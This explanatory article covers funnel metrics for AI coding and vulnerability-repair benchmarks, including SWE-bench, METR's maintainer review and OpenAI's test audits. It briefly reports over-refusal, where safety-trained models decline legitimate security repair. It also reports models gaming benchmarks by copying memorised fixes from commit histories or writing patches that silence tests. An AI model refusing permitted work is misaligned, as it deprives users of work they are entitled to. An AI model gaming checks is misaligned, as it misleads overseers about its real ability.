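# Stage-by-stage success metrics for AI assistance on multi-step engineering tasks

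## How success is counted across the steps of an engineering task

Stage-by-stage success metrics record how far an AI system gets through a multi-step task. They count how many attempts produced an answer, how many of those answers fitted into the existing program, how many of the altered programs still ran, and how many did what the person wanted, whereas a single score gives only the share of tasks that ended well. Researchers use such counts mostly in software repair and computer security, where a machine can check most of the steps. The counts bear on AI safety because developers restrict what models will do with security flaws to hinder attackers, and the same restrictions can hinder the people who repair the flaws. How much the restrictions appear to hinder repair depends a good deal on which step is measured.

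### From a request to an accepted fix

Suppose a web server crashes whenever a visitor sends it a certain malformed file. A flaw that an attacker can exploit like this is a vulnerability. Somebody reports it to the maintainers, the people in charge of the program. A programmer finds the faulty lines in the source code and writes a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The patch has to apply, meaning that the surrounding code matches the code the patch was written for. The program then has to build, meaning that a compiler translates the source code into something a computer can run. A single misspelt name can make the build fail.

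The test suite comes next. It feeds the program known inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Most of the tests are regression tests, which check that behaviour that already worked still does. For a vulnerability, the suite usually also includes a proof-of-vulnerability test, which triggers the known flaw and should no longer trigger it after a good repair. Much of the literature calls the triggering input a "proof of concept". Finally, a maintainer reads the patch and accepts it or sends it back.

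A model here means a large language model, a program trained on text and code that writes text in reply to text. A user can give it the faulty file and ask for a patch in a single reply, or run it as an agent that works on the repository (the project's full collection of files) over many turns. An agent needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its commands and collects its output. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a typical harness, which offers a command line and a file editor and stops when the model signals that it has finished or reaches its step limit.

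To compare such systems, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed marking rules. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 real vulnerabilities in Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, repaired 4 of them when it had to write each patch in one go. The same model inside an agent called OpenHands repaired 41, at about 26 times the cost per task. Both versions had the same hints about where the human fix had gone, but the agent could also run the project, see tests fail and try again, so a score measures a model together with its harness.

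### Stages, gates and the funnel

A stage is one part of the work, such as finding the faulty code or writing the fix. A gate is the check that decides whether an attempt has passed a stage, such as whether the patched program compiles. The two are easy to confuse, and doing so is harmful because a stage may have a very poor gate, such as compilation, which many bad fixes pass.

A funnel is an ordered series of gates with the number of attempts that pass each one. Le and colleagues use four gates. The patched program must first build. It must then handle the triggering input ten times in a row without failing, since some flaws appear only intermittently. Next, it must pass the project's existing regression tests. Finally, it must pass the test that the project's developers wrote when they fixed the flaw. *Beyond Refusal* (2026), a study of repair by related models that differ in how readily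 they refuse, has an earlier gate that checks whether the model gave an answer from which a patch could be extracted.

That early gate measures coverage, the share of requests that get a usable answer, one that is neither a refusal nor malformed. Coverage is the natural metric for detecting the drawbacks of a safety intervention, a measure meant to prevent harmful assistance, such as refusal training, a filter or restricted access. Such a measure can cause over-refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. To estimate the effect, some studies use a refusal-ablated model, a version of a released model that researchers have modified to refuse less.

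Pass rates after the first gate take two forms. The cumulative pass rate divides the number of attempts that pass a gate and all earlier ones by the total number of attempts. The conditional pass rate divides that same number by the number of attempts that passed the previous gate. Attrition is the loss of attempts between one gate and the next. End-to-end success is the cumulative pass rate at the last gate, which is the share of all attempts that pass every gate.

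If $n_0$ attempts go in and $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_k$ survive the successive gates, then

$$\frac{n_k}{n_0} = \frac{n_1}{n_0} \times \frac{n_2}{n_1} \times \cdots \times \frac{n_k}{n_{k-1}}$$

The number of attempts that pass each intermediate step is the numerator of that step's conditional pass rate and the denominator of the next, so these counts cancel when the rates are multiplied. The end-to-end success rate is therefore the product of the conditional pass rates, whether or not the steps are independent of one another.

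An invented example shows what the product can hide. Two systems each receive 100 repair requests.

| | Requests | Usable answer | Compiles | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, attempts left | 100 | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Conditional pass rate | | 90% | 67% | 33% |
| Attrition | | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| System B, attempts left | 100 | 50 | 45 | 20 |
| Conditional pass rate | | 50% | 90% | 44% |
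| Attrition | | 50 | 5 | 25 |

Systems A and B both score 20%. A nearly always answers, but two thirds of its programs that compile fail the tests. Perfect coverage would raise its score only to about 22%, so its maintainers should work on the quality of its fixes, perhaps by letting it run the tests. Half of B's requests yield no usable answer, and perfect coverage would double its score to 40% if the later conditional rates held. Its maintainers should therefore find out why those requests fail. The cause could be a strict filter or a harness that fails to read good output.

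The 50 requests that B drops may be harder than the ones it answers, in which case eliminating the dropouts would add fewer than the 20 successes calculated above. B's higher rate at the last gate (44%, against A's 33%) also does not prove that B writes better fixes, because each rate covers only the attempts that reached that gate in its own system, a distortion called survivor selection.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that if each stage $j$ in a chain fails with probability at most $\delta_j$ from every correct state in which it might start, the whole chain succeeds with probability at least the product of the terms $(1-\delta_j)$. Under that condition, four stages that each fail at most 5% of the time would succeed together at least 81% of the time. The result does not justify measuring each stage separately on clean inputs and multiplying the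 success rates, because an average over those inputs may not hold for the states that earlier stages produce.

A stage can serve as a gate only if no attempt can succeed without passing it, and not every stage meets that condition. *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents reconstruct scientific images from raw measurements, records separately whether the agent's plan was correct and whether the final result passed. Of 28 tasks with an incorrect plan, 4 still passed, either because visible run-time errors led the agent to correct itself or because a different method happened to work well enough. A funnel with "correct plan" as a gate would have counted those four as failures.

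### Plausible patches and correct ones

Most stage-by-stage evaluations end with a test suite, which checks only some of what a program has to do. A code change that passes the available tests is called a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. Le and colleagues give an example from PHP, whose `range()` function produces a list of values between two endpoints and crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])`. One possible patch adds a check where the crash occurred and throws an error unless both endpoints are text. This stops the crash and passes the old tests, but it also rejects mixed endpoints such as `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to allow and the developers' own fix handles properly. Without the developers' test, both patches would count as successes.

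A 2015 study of GenProg, then a leading program for repairing C software, showed that plausible patches can far outnumber correct ones. GenProg made small random edits to a faulty program, mostly by deleting or copying existing statements, and favoured variants that passed more tests, until one passed them all. A 2012 paper reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects for $8 each. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*) applied the published patches, rebuilt the programs and compared their outputs on the tests with the correct ones. Of the 55 defects, 18 had at least one plausible patch, meaning one that gave the correct output on every test, and 2 had a correct patch. Of the 414 patches reported, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct.

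Different problems arose at two stages. The drop from 414 to 110 came from faulty measurement. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited normally, not what it produced. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and the harness ran it on the patched copy of PHP, so a patch that crashed the script could register as a pass. Qi and colleagues call such checks "weak proxies".

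The drop from 110 plausible patches to 5 correct ones came from weak test suites. A typical suite had one test that exposed the defect and no other test of the same feature, so the simplest way to pass was to remove the feature. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion or an early exit. One set of patches removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which reintroduced an old vulnerability that could let a remote attacker run code.

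The same researchers also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes statements, forces a branch to go one way, or makes a function return early. On the same 105 defects, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg and 27 and 3 for a third system, AE. Kali's correct patches were for defects where removing functionality was the right fix. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) shows that for one of them, a bug in PHP's `substr_compare` function, the developers had removed the same condition.

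Kali searched with a repaired harness, whereas GenProg's published patches came from searches that the faulty harness had often stopped too early, so the harness may account for part of the gap between 27 and 18. It is less likely to explain the gap in correct patches. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg's failed searches with the repaired harness and stronger tests, GenProg produced 13 new patches, all incorrect, and after they added two more tests it produced none. They judged correctness themselves, but for every patch they rejected they supplied a test that exposes the remaining defect. Also, 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of function with no bug to fix, so a success rate out of 105 is rather unfair to any repair tool.

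Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that correct patches were also sparse among many plausible ones in systems with richer sets of possible edits than GenProg's.

Plausible patches from current systems are far more likely to be correct than GenProg's, under 5% of which were. Across the six systems that Bui and colleagues tested, 119 patches blocked the exploit and 104 of those also kept the project's other tests passing. Two reviewers confirmed 98 of the 104 (94%) as equivalent to the developers' fix. *BRIEF* (2026) gives a repair agent a vetted plan before it writes any code. With the model GPT-6-Luna, on a standard collection of Java bugs, it produced 336 plausible patches, of which 256 (76%) were correct. The tasks and test suites differ too much for these percentages to form a single trend. Wu, Feng and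 colleagues stress in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) that a patch is plausible only relative to a particular test suite.

Wu and colleagues also separate the checks that a system sees while it works from those that the evaluators hold back, a distinction that matters a great deal for agents. The agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) compiles its patch, replays the crash and runs the existing tests after every edit, and a run ends early only when all three checks succeed. If evaluators measured success with the same three checks, they would see few of such an agent's submitted patches fail and learn almost nothing about whether the patches are correct. A patch that passes can still leave the flaw open to some other input, which is why *ContraFix* (2026) has people review patches that have passed every automatic check.

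### The gates in vulnerability repair, and what each one counts

In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", the usual label for a survey in security research), Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) set out five rates for judging repair tools. It has become common to check in sequence whether a patch applies, compiles, passes tests and matches the human fix. The paper tests seven tools for C and C++ this way. Two of them, VulRepair and VulMaster, are trained models that wrote 50 candidate patches for each vulnerability. A third, VulnFix, works out a condition that would keep the program from crashing and adds a check for it.

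| Rate | Requirement | Unit | VulRepair | VulMaster | VulnFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration | the patch applies | patches | 2,695 of 4,050 | 3,197 of 4,050 | 25 of 25 |
| Compilation | the program builds | patches | 507 of 4,050 | 564 of 4,050 | 25 of 25 |
| Test pass | exploit blocked, available function tests pass | patches | 175 of 4,050 | 66 of 4,050 | 24 of 25 |
| Consistency | at least one patch identical to the human fix | vulnerabilities | 0 of 81 | 2 of 81 | 8 of 135 |
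| Success | at least one patch identical or equivalent to it | vulnerabilities | 0 of 81 | 2 of 81 | 14 of 135 |

Restoration, compilation and test pass are rates over candidate patches, while consistency and success are rates over vulnerabilities, so the chain formula does not work across the change from patches to vulnerabilities. With 50 candidates per vulnerability, VulRepair's 175 test-passing patches could come from as few as four vulnerabilities. VulRepair has more than twice as many test-passing patches as VulMaster, but it repaired no vulnerabilities, while VulMaster repaired two.

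VulnFix shows the opposite problem. Its test pass rate is 96%, but the tool produced no patch for 110 of its 135 vulnerabilities. Counted in vulnerabilities, the totals from start to finish are 135, 25, 25, 24 and 14. The conditional rates are 19%, 100%, 96% and 58%, and their product is the 10% in the bottom row. Nearly all the losses come from coverage, the share of vulnerabilities for which the tool produces a patch, which the survey's patch-based rates leave out.

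The two rates at the bottom use the human fix as the standard. Identity is too strict a test, because 45 of the 177 correct patches in a study cited by Wu and colleagues differed in wording from the developers' version. Equivalence is fairer but needs expert readers, who do not always agree. The human fix can also be wrong. A second 2025 survey, also titled *SoK*, cites an estimate that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to fully fix the vulnerability and 5% introducing a new one.

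Compilation success rates may reflect the evaluation set-up, even though compilation seems the most reliable check. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) attributes about 64% of the compile failures in its experiments to causes other than bad code from the model, mainly that the evaluation compiled single functions without the surrounding project. Bui and colleagues omit the compilation check because it provides very little information in Python.

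Success can also be measured after a fix is accepted, by whether it is later rolled back. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that 0.53% of fixes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair pipeline for partner organisations, were rolled back. This measure misses faults that nobody notices, but unlike any benchmark, it reflects the judgement of people who have to keep using the patched software.

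### What stage counts offer, and what one score offers

Stage counts are promising mainly as a way to diagnose failures. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) followed 240 sequences through a chain of language-model steps while the experimenters deliberately damaged the evidence. A single score would show only that 17 sequences succeeded. Stage counts show that in 143 of the others, output failed a format check and the failure carried through to later steps. In another 71, the system noticed the damaged evidence but did not recover from it. Repairing the format or the check might fix many of the 143 failures, but the 71 need a different remedy.

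Checkpoints within a task sometimes change the explanation for a model's failure. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be bad at reusing information it had found earlier, but checkpoints showed that it had mostly failed to reach the state it was supposed to reuse.

Stage counts can also show partial progress. *MLOps-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on production machine-learning code, reports both the share of tasks that pass every test and the share of individual tests passed. The gap between the two shows that many runs made substantial progress but failed at least one test. On a hard benchmark, where final scores are near zero, a measure of partial progress may be the only one that changes.

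With a single score, two systems that approach a task differently, such as one with a written plan and one without, can face the same final check, and nobody has to agree on what the stages are. The score also gives developers a clear target, and it often measures what the user cares about. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses strict success over a whole episode as its headline figure because one omitted or repeated step fails the user, however well the rest went. Le and colleagues grant that the usual pass mark, whether the supplied tests pass, is "cheap and objective", but they object that it does not distinguish between a patch the maintainers would have accepted, one that merely silences the test, and one that the agent copied from the project's later history.

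## SWE-bench: from a patch that applies to a patch that maintainers accept

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark for repairing real software. The original 2023 paper reported how often patches applied and how often they passed the tests. The public rankings now show only the test result. More recent studies also check whether maintainers would accept the patches that pass. Audits have found that many of the tests were wrong.

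### How an issue becomes a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug opens an issue, a numbered post that describes the problem. A programmer may respond with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. Maintainers review the change and merge it into the project if they are satisfied.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into repair tasks. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying each human fix, and dropped any task that failed to install or in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

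A model receives the issue text and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The harness tries to apply the model's patch. If that fails, it tries to correct the patch file's formatting and applies it again. A patch that fails twice scores zero. If the patch applies, the harness runs two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the issue is gone. The "pass-to-pass" tests are regression tests. An issue counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

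A typical task has about 50 regression tests, but 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so the evidence that a patch fixes the reported problem is often a single test. "Resolved" therefore means only that the patch is plausible.

### Two numbers in 2023, one on the leaderboard

The paper gave an applied rate and a resolved rate for each model. These figures come from its revised 2024 text, and the last column is the resolved rate divided by the applied rate.

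| Model | Patch applied | Issue resolved | Resolved, as a share of applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.56% | 3.79% | 8.1% |
| Claude 2 | 43.07% | 1.97% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 26.90% | 1.31% | 4.9% |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 53.62% | 0.70% | 1.3% |

Claude 2's rates correspond to about 988 applied patches and 45 resolved issues out of 2,294. More than half of its attempts failed before any test ran, largely because models of that period had trouble writing a well-formed patch file in a single reply. Once a patch applied, Claude 2 and GPT-4-turbo resolved issues at about the same rate, so Claude 2 had the higher final score because more of its patches applied.

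The applied rate would have been a poor way to rank the models. SWE-Llama 13b, an open model that Jimenez and colleagues trained on human fixes, had the highest applied rate in the table but ranked last on issues resolved. The training probably taught it more about what a patch looks like than about how to repair a program.

In one experiment, the researchers showed Claude 2 only the code around the lines that the human fix had changed. Its applied rate rose to 68.18% and its resolved rate to 5.93%. Using the two rates together helps explain why the resolved rate tripled. Patches applied about 1.6 times as often, and those that applied passed the tests about 1.9 times as often.

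Jimenez and colleagues gave the benchmark one metric, the percentage of tasks resolved, and the public leaderboards adopted it. Martinez and Franch (2026) studied two of these leaderboards in *What's in a Benchmark?*. One ranks systems on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that is cheaper to run, and the other on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human engineers had screened. By September 2025, the Lite leaderboard had 79 entries and the Verified leaderboard had 133, each with a name, a date, the percentage resolved and a link. The SWE-bench site still reports that one percentage for each entry.

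The software behind the leaderboards keeps separate counts, listed in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, for empty patches, for attempts that produced no result (often because the patch did not apply) and for patches that ran but failed the tests. Anyone who runs the evaluation can use these counts to work out how many attempts reached each stage, which isn't possible from the leaderboard alone.

An agent edits the files directly, and the harness usually works out the patch from those edits, so the patch nearly always applies. That was a reasonable argument for dropping the applied rate, but agents can still fail before the tests. nilenso's *Reference Tables* track two models through 730 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench.

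| Model | Tasks | Submitted a patch | Resolved | Resolved, as a share of submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 730 | 718 | 319 (43.7%) | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 730 | 623 | 265 (36.3%) | 42.5% |

The final scores differ by 7.4 percentage points, but the success rates on submitted patches differ by only 1.9. If GPT-5 had submitted patches as often as Sonnet 4.5, with the same success rate as before, it would have scored about 42%, or somewhat less if the 107 tasks without a patch were harder than average. Someone choosing between the two models would want to know whether a longer time limit or a different harness could close most of the gap.

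### What maintainers do with patches that pass

A real pull request also has to satisfy a maintainer. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of how many AI-written changes maintainers would accept. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The changes covered 95 issues and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

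The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. They accepted the change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. To make allowances for the models, METR removed stray debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore the absence of new tests, which they would normally require.

Maintainers can also turn down good work. To measure how often, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

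On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that about 56 of every 100 attempts passed the tests, and that the maintainers would have merged about 21 of the 100, or just over 30 after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' strictness.

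The size of the gap depends on a baseline of only 47 human changes. Their 68% acceptance rate is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be substantial across that range, shrinking to about 18 points if the true rate were 55% and widening to about 30 if it were 81%.

The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Some rejected changes therefore did not work, even though they had passed every test. The reasons varied by model. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of the 95 issues, against 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes. The main difference was that attempts that would have failed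 the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet now failed only on code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61 issues, about as many as the best Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human contributors normally revise after feedback, and the human changes in the baseline were finished versions. Better instructions or one round of comments might fix many of the quality problems. The study provides good evidence about how much unrevised output a maintainer could merge, but only weak evidence about how much work the rest would need to become acceptable.

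There is also little evidence that the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Turning review comments into tests

Asking maintainers to judge patches takes up their time, and two maintainers may disagree. In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used tests for the kinds of requirement that reviewers impose. They used a language model to find testable requirements in real review comments. An agent then applied each requirement to a suitable place in another project, introduced a bug there and wrote two sets of tests. The functional tests check whether the bug is gone, and the constraint tests check whether the fix meets the reviewer's requirement.

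In one task, a function that saves tables for the statistics program Stata silently accepts data types it cannot handle. The functional test requires an error for these types, and the constraint test requires the error message to name the unsupported type. Each task comes with one reference patch that passes only the functional tests and another that passes both sets, which shows that a patch can fix the bug without satisfying the constraint, but that doing both is possible. The benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 Python projects, and people inspected all of the tasks.

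Four models attempted every task once, with the constraint stated in plain language.

| Model | Attempts | Pass functional tests | Also pass constraint tests | Conditional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 303 | 227 | 160 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 303 | 202 | 130 | 64% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 303 | 187 | 120 | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 303 | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| All four | 1,212 | 644 | 423 | 66% |

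Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) broke a constraint that the agent had been told about. An evaluation that used only functional tests would have counted these 221 as successes. The three stronger models had particular trouble with requirements to apply a fix beyond the reported case or to clean up resources properly. Small local edits often don't meet these requirements.

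He and colleagues also ran the same tasks without telling the agents about the constraint. Their published rates imply that 706 repairs then passed the functional tests and 360 passed both sets of tests. Stating the constraint lowered the number of functional passes to 644 but raised the number of complete successes to 423. A team that looked only at the functional tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether to give agents its review rules.

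The conditional rate can also mislead. When GPT-4o-mini was told the constraint, its conditional pass rate rose from 21% to 46%, mostly because the denominator shrank. Its functional passes, which form the denominator, fell from 48 to 28, while its complete successes rose from 10 to 13.

SWE-Gate has some weaknesses as a stand-in for maintainers. The bugs are artificial, and each model had only one attempt per task, so small differences may be chance. The constraints cover only what a test can check, which leaves out much of what METR's maintainers called code quality. It is also debatable whether an agent should fail for breaking a rule it was never told. A good engineer could infer some of these rules from the surrounding code but would have to guess others.

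### When the gate itself is wrong

Unstated requirements also contributed to the decline of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that OpenAI released because some tasks in the original benchmark were unfair or impossible (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 made the final set. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the subset.

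One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow, meaning that they insisted on a particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool called pyreverse to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the human fix had created and the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other function name failed.
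- In 26 tasks the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for behaviour that the task did not describe. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the task described only one of them and the tests covered all three.
- The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous faults.

The original benchmark was supposed to exclude tests that call functions first introduced by the human fix, so both that filter and the three engineers had missed the pyreverse task.

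The other reason was contamination: models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the task description, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the software. Contamination makes narrow tests much more harmful, because a model that has memorized the human fix can pass them while a model that solves the problem independently may fail.

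OpenAI's and METR's findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted cases in which the tests had rejected an acceptable patch. The first count can be higher because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong. METR had its maintainers review the 31 patches that had failed the tests, which covered 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue (3.7%). With so few issues, the true rate could be almost 20%.

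OpenAI's sample consisted of tasks that a model had often failed, so it could not show how often bad patches pass. An audit of such tasks will mostly find tests that are too strict. Finding tests that are too lax requires examining the patches that passed, as METR did.

OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The benchmark has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

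For this audit, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Some tests were too strict, and some prompts left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers gave insufficient test coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents gave it for 4.1%.

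An independent audit (*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, LessWrong) found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

An invented example shows how a wrong gate affects a funnel. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 500 good patches and 500 bad ones, and 100 of the bad ones pass the tests. Maintainers accept 80% of the good patches that reach them and none of the bad ones. A year later, 90% of the accepted patches are still in use.

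| | Tests pass every good patch | Tests reject 10% of good patches |
|---|---|---|
| Good patches that pass the tests | 500 | 450 |
| Bad patches that pass the tests | 100 | 100 |
| All patches that pass the tests | 600 | 550 |
| Patches that maintainers accept | 400 | 360 |
| Patches still in use after a year | 360 | 324 |
| Maintainers' acceptance rate | 67% | 65% |

The faulty tests remove 50 good patches that later gates cannot recover, so the last two counts are each 10% too low. The maintainers' acceptance rate also falls, even though they judge patches as before, because bad patches now make up a larger share of what they see. Errors like this accumulate across gates, so if three gates each wrongly rejected 10% of good patches, only 73% of the good patches would pass all three.

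Wrongly accepted patches are easier to deal with if a reliable check comes later. In the example, the maintainers catch all 100 bad patches. If the tests are the last check, as in SWE-bench, nobody catches them, and the two kinds of error can partly cancel out in the total. A benchmark that rejects 50 good patches and accepts 50 bad ones reports the correct total even though it misjudges 100 patches.

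If a gate rejects 10% of good patches from every system, the ranking stays the same, and dividing each score by 0.9 corrects it. METR divides by 68% to correct for strict maintainers in the same way. This correction fails when the errors affect some systems more than others. Suppose one system writes 500 good patches and loses 50 to narrow tests, while another writes 480 and loses none because it has memorized the expected function names. The weaker system then scores higher, 480 to 450.

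### The benchmarks in late 2026

Scores on SWE-benchVerified are now close to the maximum. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page as of 1 September 2026. It no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered seriously flawed. Some of these passes may come from memory, as OpenAI's findings would suggest, and others from good guesses about what the tests require or from tasks that were less unfair than the engineers believed. The score alone does not show which of these explanations are correct.

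Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. It had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors. OpenAI audited only about a quarter of the benchmark and found 82 flawed tasks, which make up 16% of the full benchmark.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that AI companies still publish scores on these benchmarks, with footnotes about memorisation. He proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail with the reviewers' findings, the tests' unstated requirements, and a second score on any cleaner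 subset of tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate that second score for its two audits, because the company did not publish which tasks it had judged to be broken.

Some newer benchmarks require more than passing tests. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* tests whether the code works and also measures its quality based on each project's practices. SWE-CoWork places agents in a simulated software company where they have to gather requirements from 26 simulated colleagues. In *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, Faisal (2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of SWE-CoWork's fail-to-pass tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of their 101 assignments. These two figures do not form a funnel, because the first is a share of tests and the second is a share of assignments.

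## Finding the step at which a repair went wrong

A funnel records the gate at which each attempt failed, but the mistake may have happened much earlier. An agent that misunderstands a bug report in its first message can still write code that compiles, and fail only when the tests run. Researchers have begun to search traces, which are saved records of an agent's messages, commands and edits, for the point where the work first went wrong. Traces are especially useful when a bad patch passes every gate.

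### Patches that pass but stay insecure

A silent failure is a patch that passes the available checks but leaves a vulnerability in the program or adds one. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?*, collected 95 of them by giving 150 Python tasks to 36 agents, made by combining six harnesses with six models. Half the tasks came from CVEfixes, a database of real vulnerabilities and their fixes, and half from SecurityEval, a set of prompts for testing whether generated code is secure.

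Of 5,400 runs, 3,684 delivered a valid change, and 3,175 of those changes passed the syntax and functional checks. Automatic security screening flagged 331 of those that passed. An annotator reviewed all of them and confirmed 95 as insecure, including some that only partly fixed the flaw.

The confirmed failures make up 3% of the patches that passed. The true share may be higher, because nobody reviewed the 2,844 patches that the screening cleared. The functional checks were also weak for SecurityEval, which has no tests, so a patch passed if its imports worked and it kept the original functions and classes. The 95 failures come from only 19 tasks, and a single task accounts for 16 of the failures, so percentages of the 95 are less certain than they look.

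### How SAGE picks a turn

Bai and colleagues propose Security Awareness Gap Evaluation (SAGE), which first divides a trace into turns. A turn is one message from the agent together with the commands, results and edits that belong to it. A language model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scores each turn from 0 to 3 on whether the agent recognised the threat, proposed a defence, tested that defence, and identified all the code that needed attention. The judge receives the trace only up to the turn it is scoring, without the outcome of the run. It must support every score above zero with an exact quotation.

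Separately, SAGE compares successive versions of the code. If the vulnerable lines were in the original file, the agent inherited the flaw. If not, SAGE looks for the edit that added them, which the study calls the introducing write. A fixed rule then selects the earliest turn that fits one of these descriptions:

- **Inadequate defence:** the agent proposes a defence against the flaw, but the final patch is still vulnerable.
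- **Unaddressed requirement:** the agent has an opportunity to deal with the security problem but mentions neither the threat nor a defence.
- **Defect in the code change:** the agent writes the vulnerable code, and no turn fits the other two descriptions.

In one run, a planning agent chose AES encryption in ECB mode at turn 1. ECB turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns in the data remain visible. The vulnerable code entered the file two turns later. Comparing file versions would lead a developer only to that edit, while SAGE traces the vulnerability back to the plan.

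| Origin | Inherited flaw | Flaw added by the agent | No identifiable code location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
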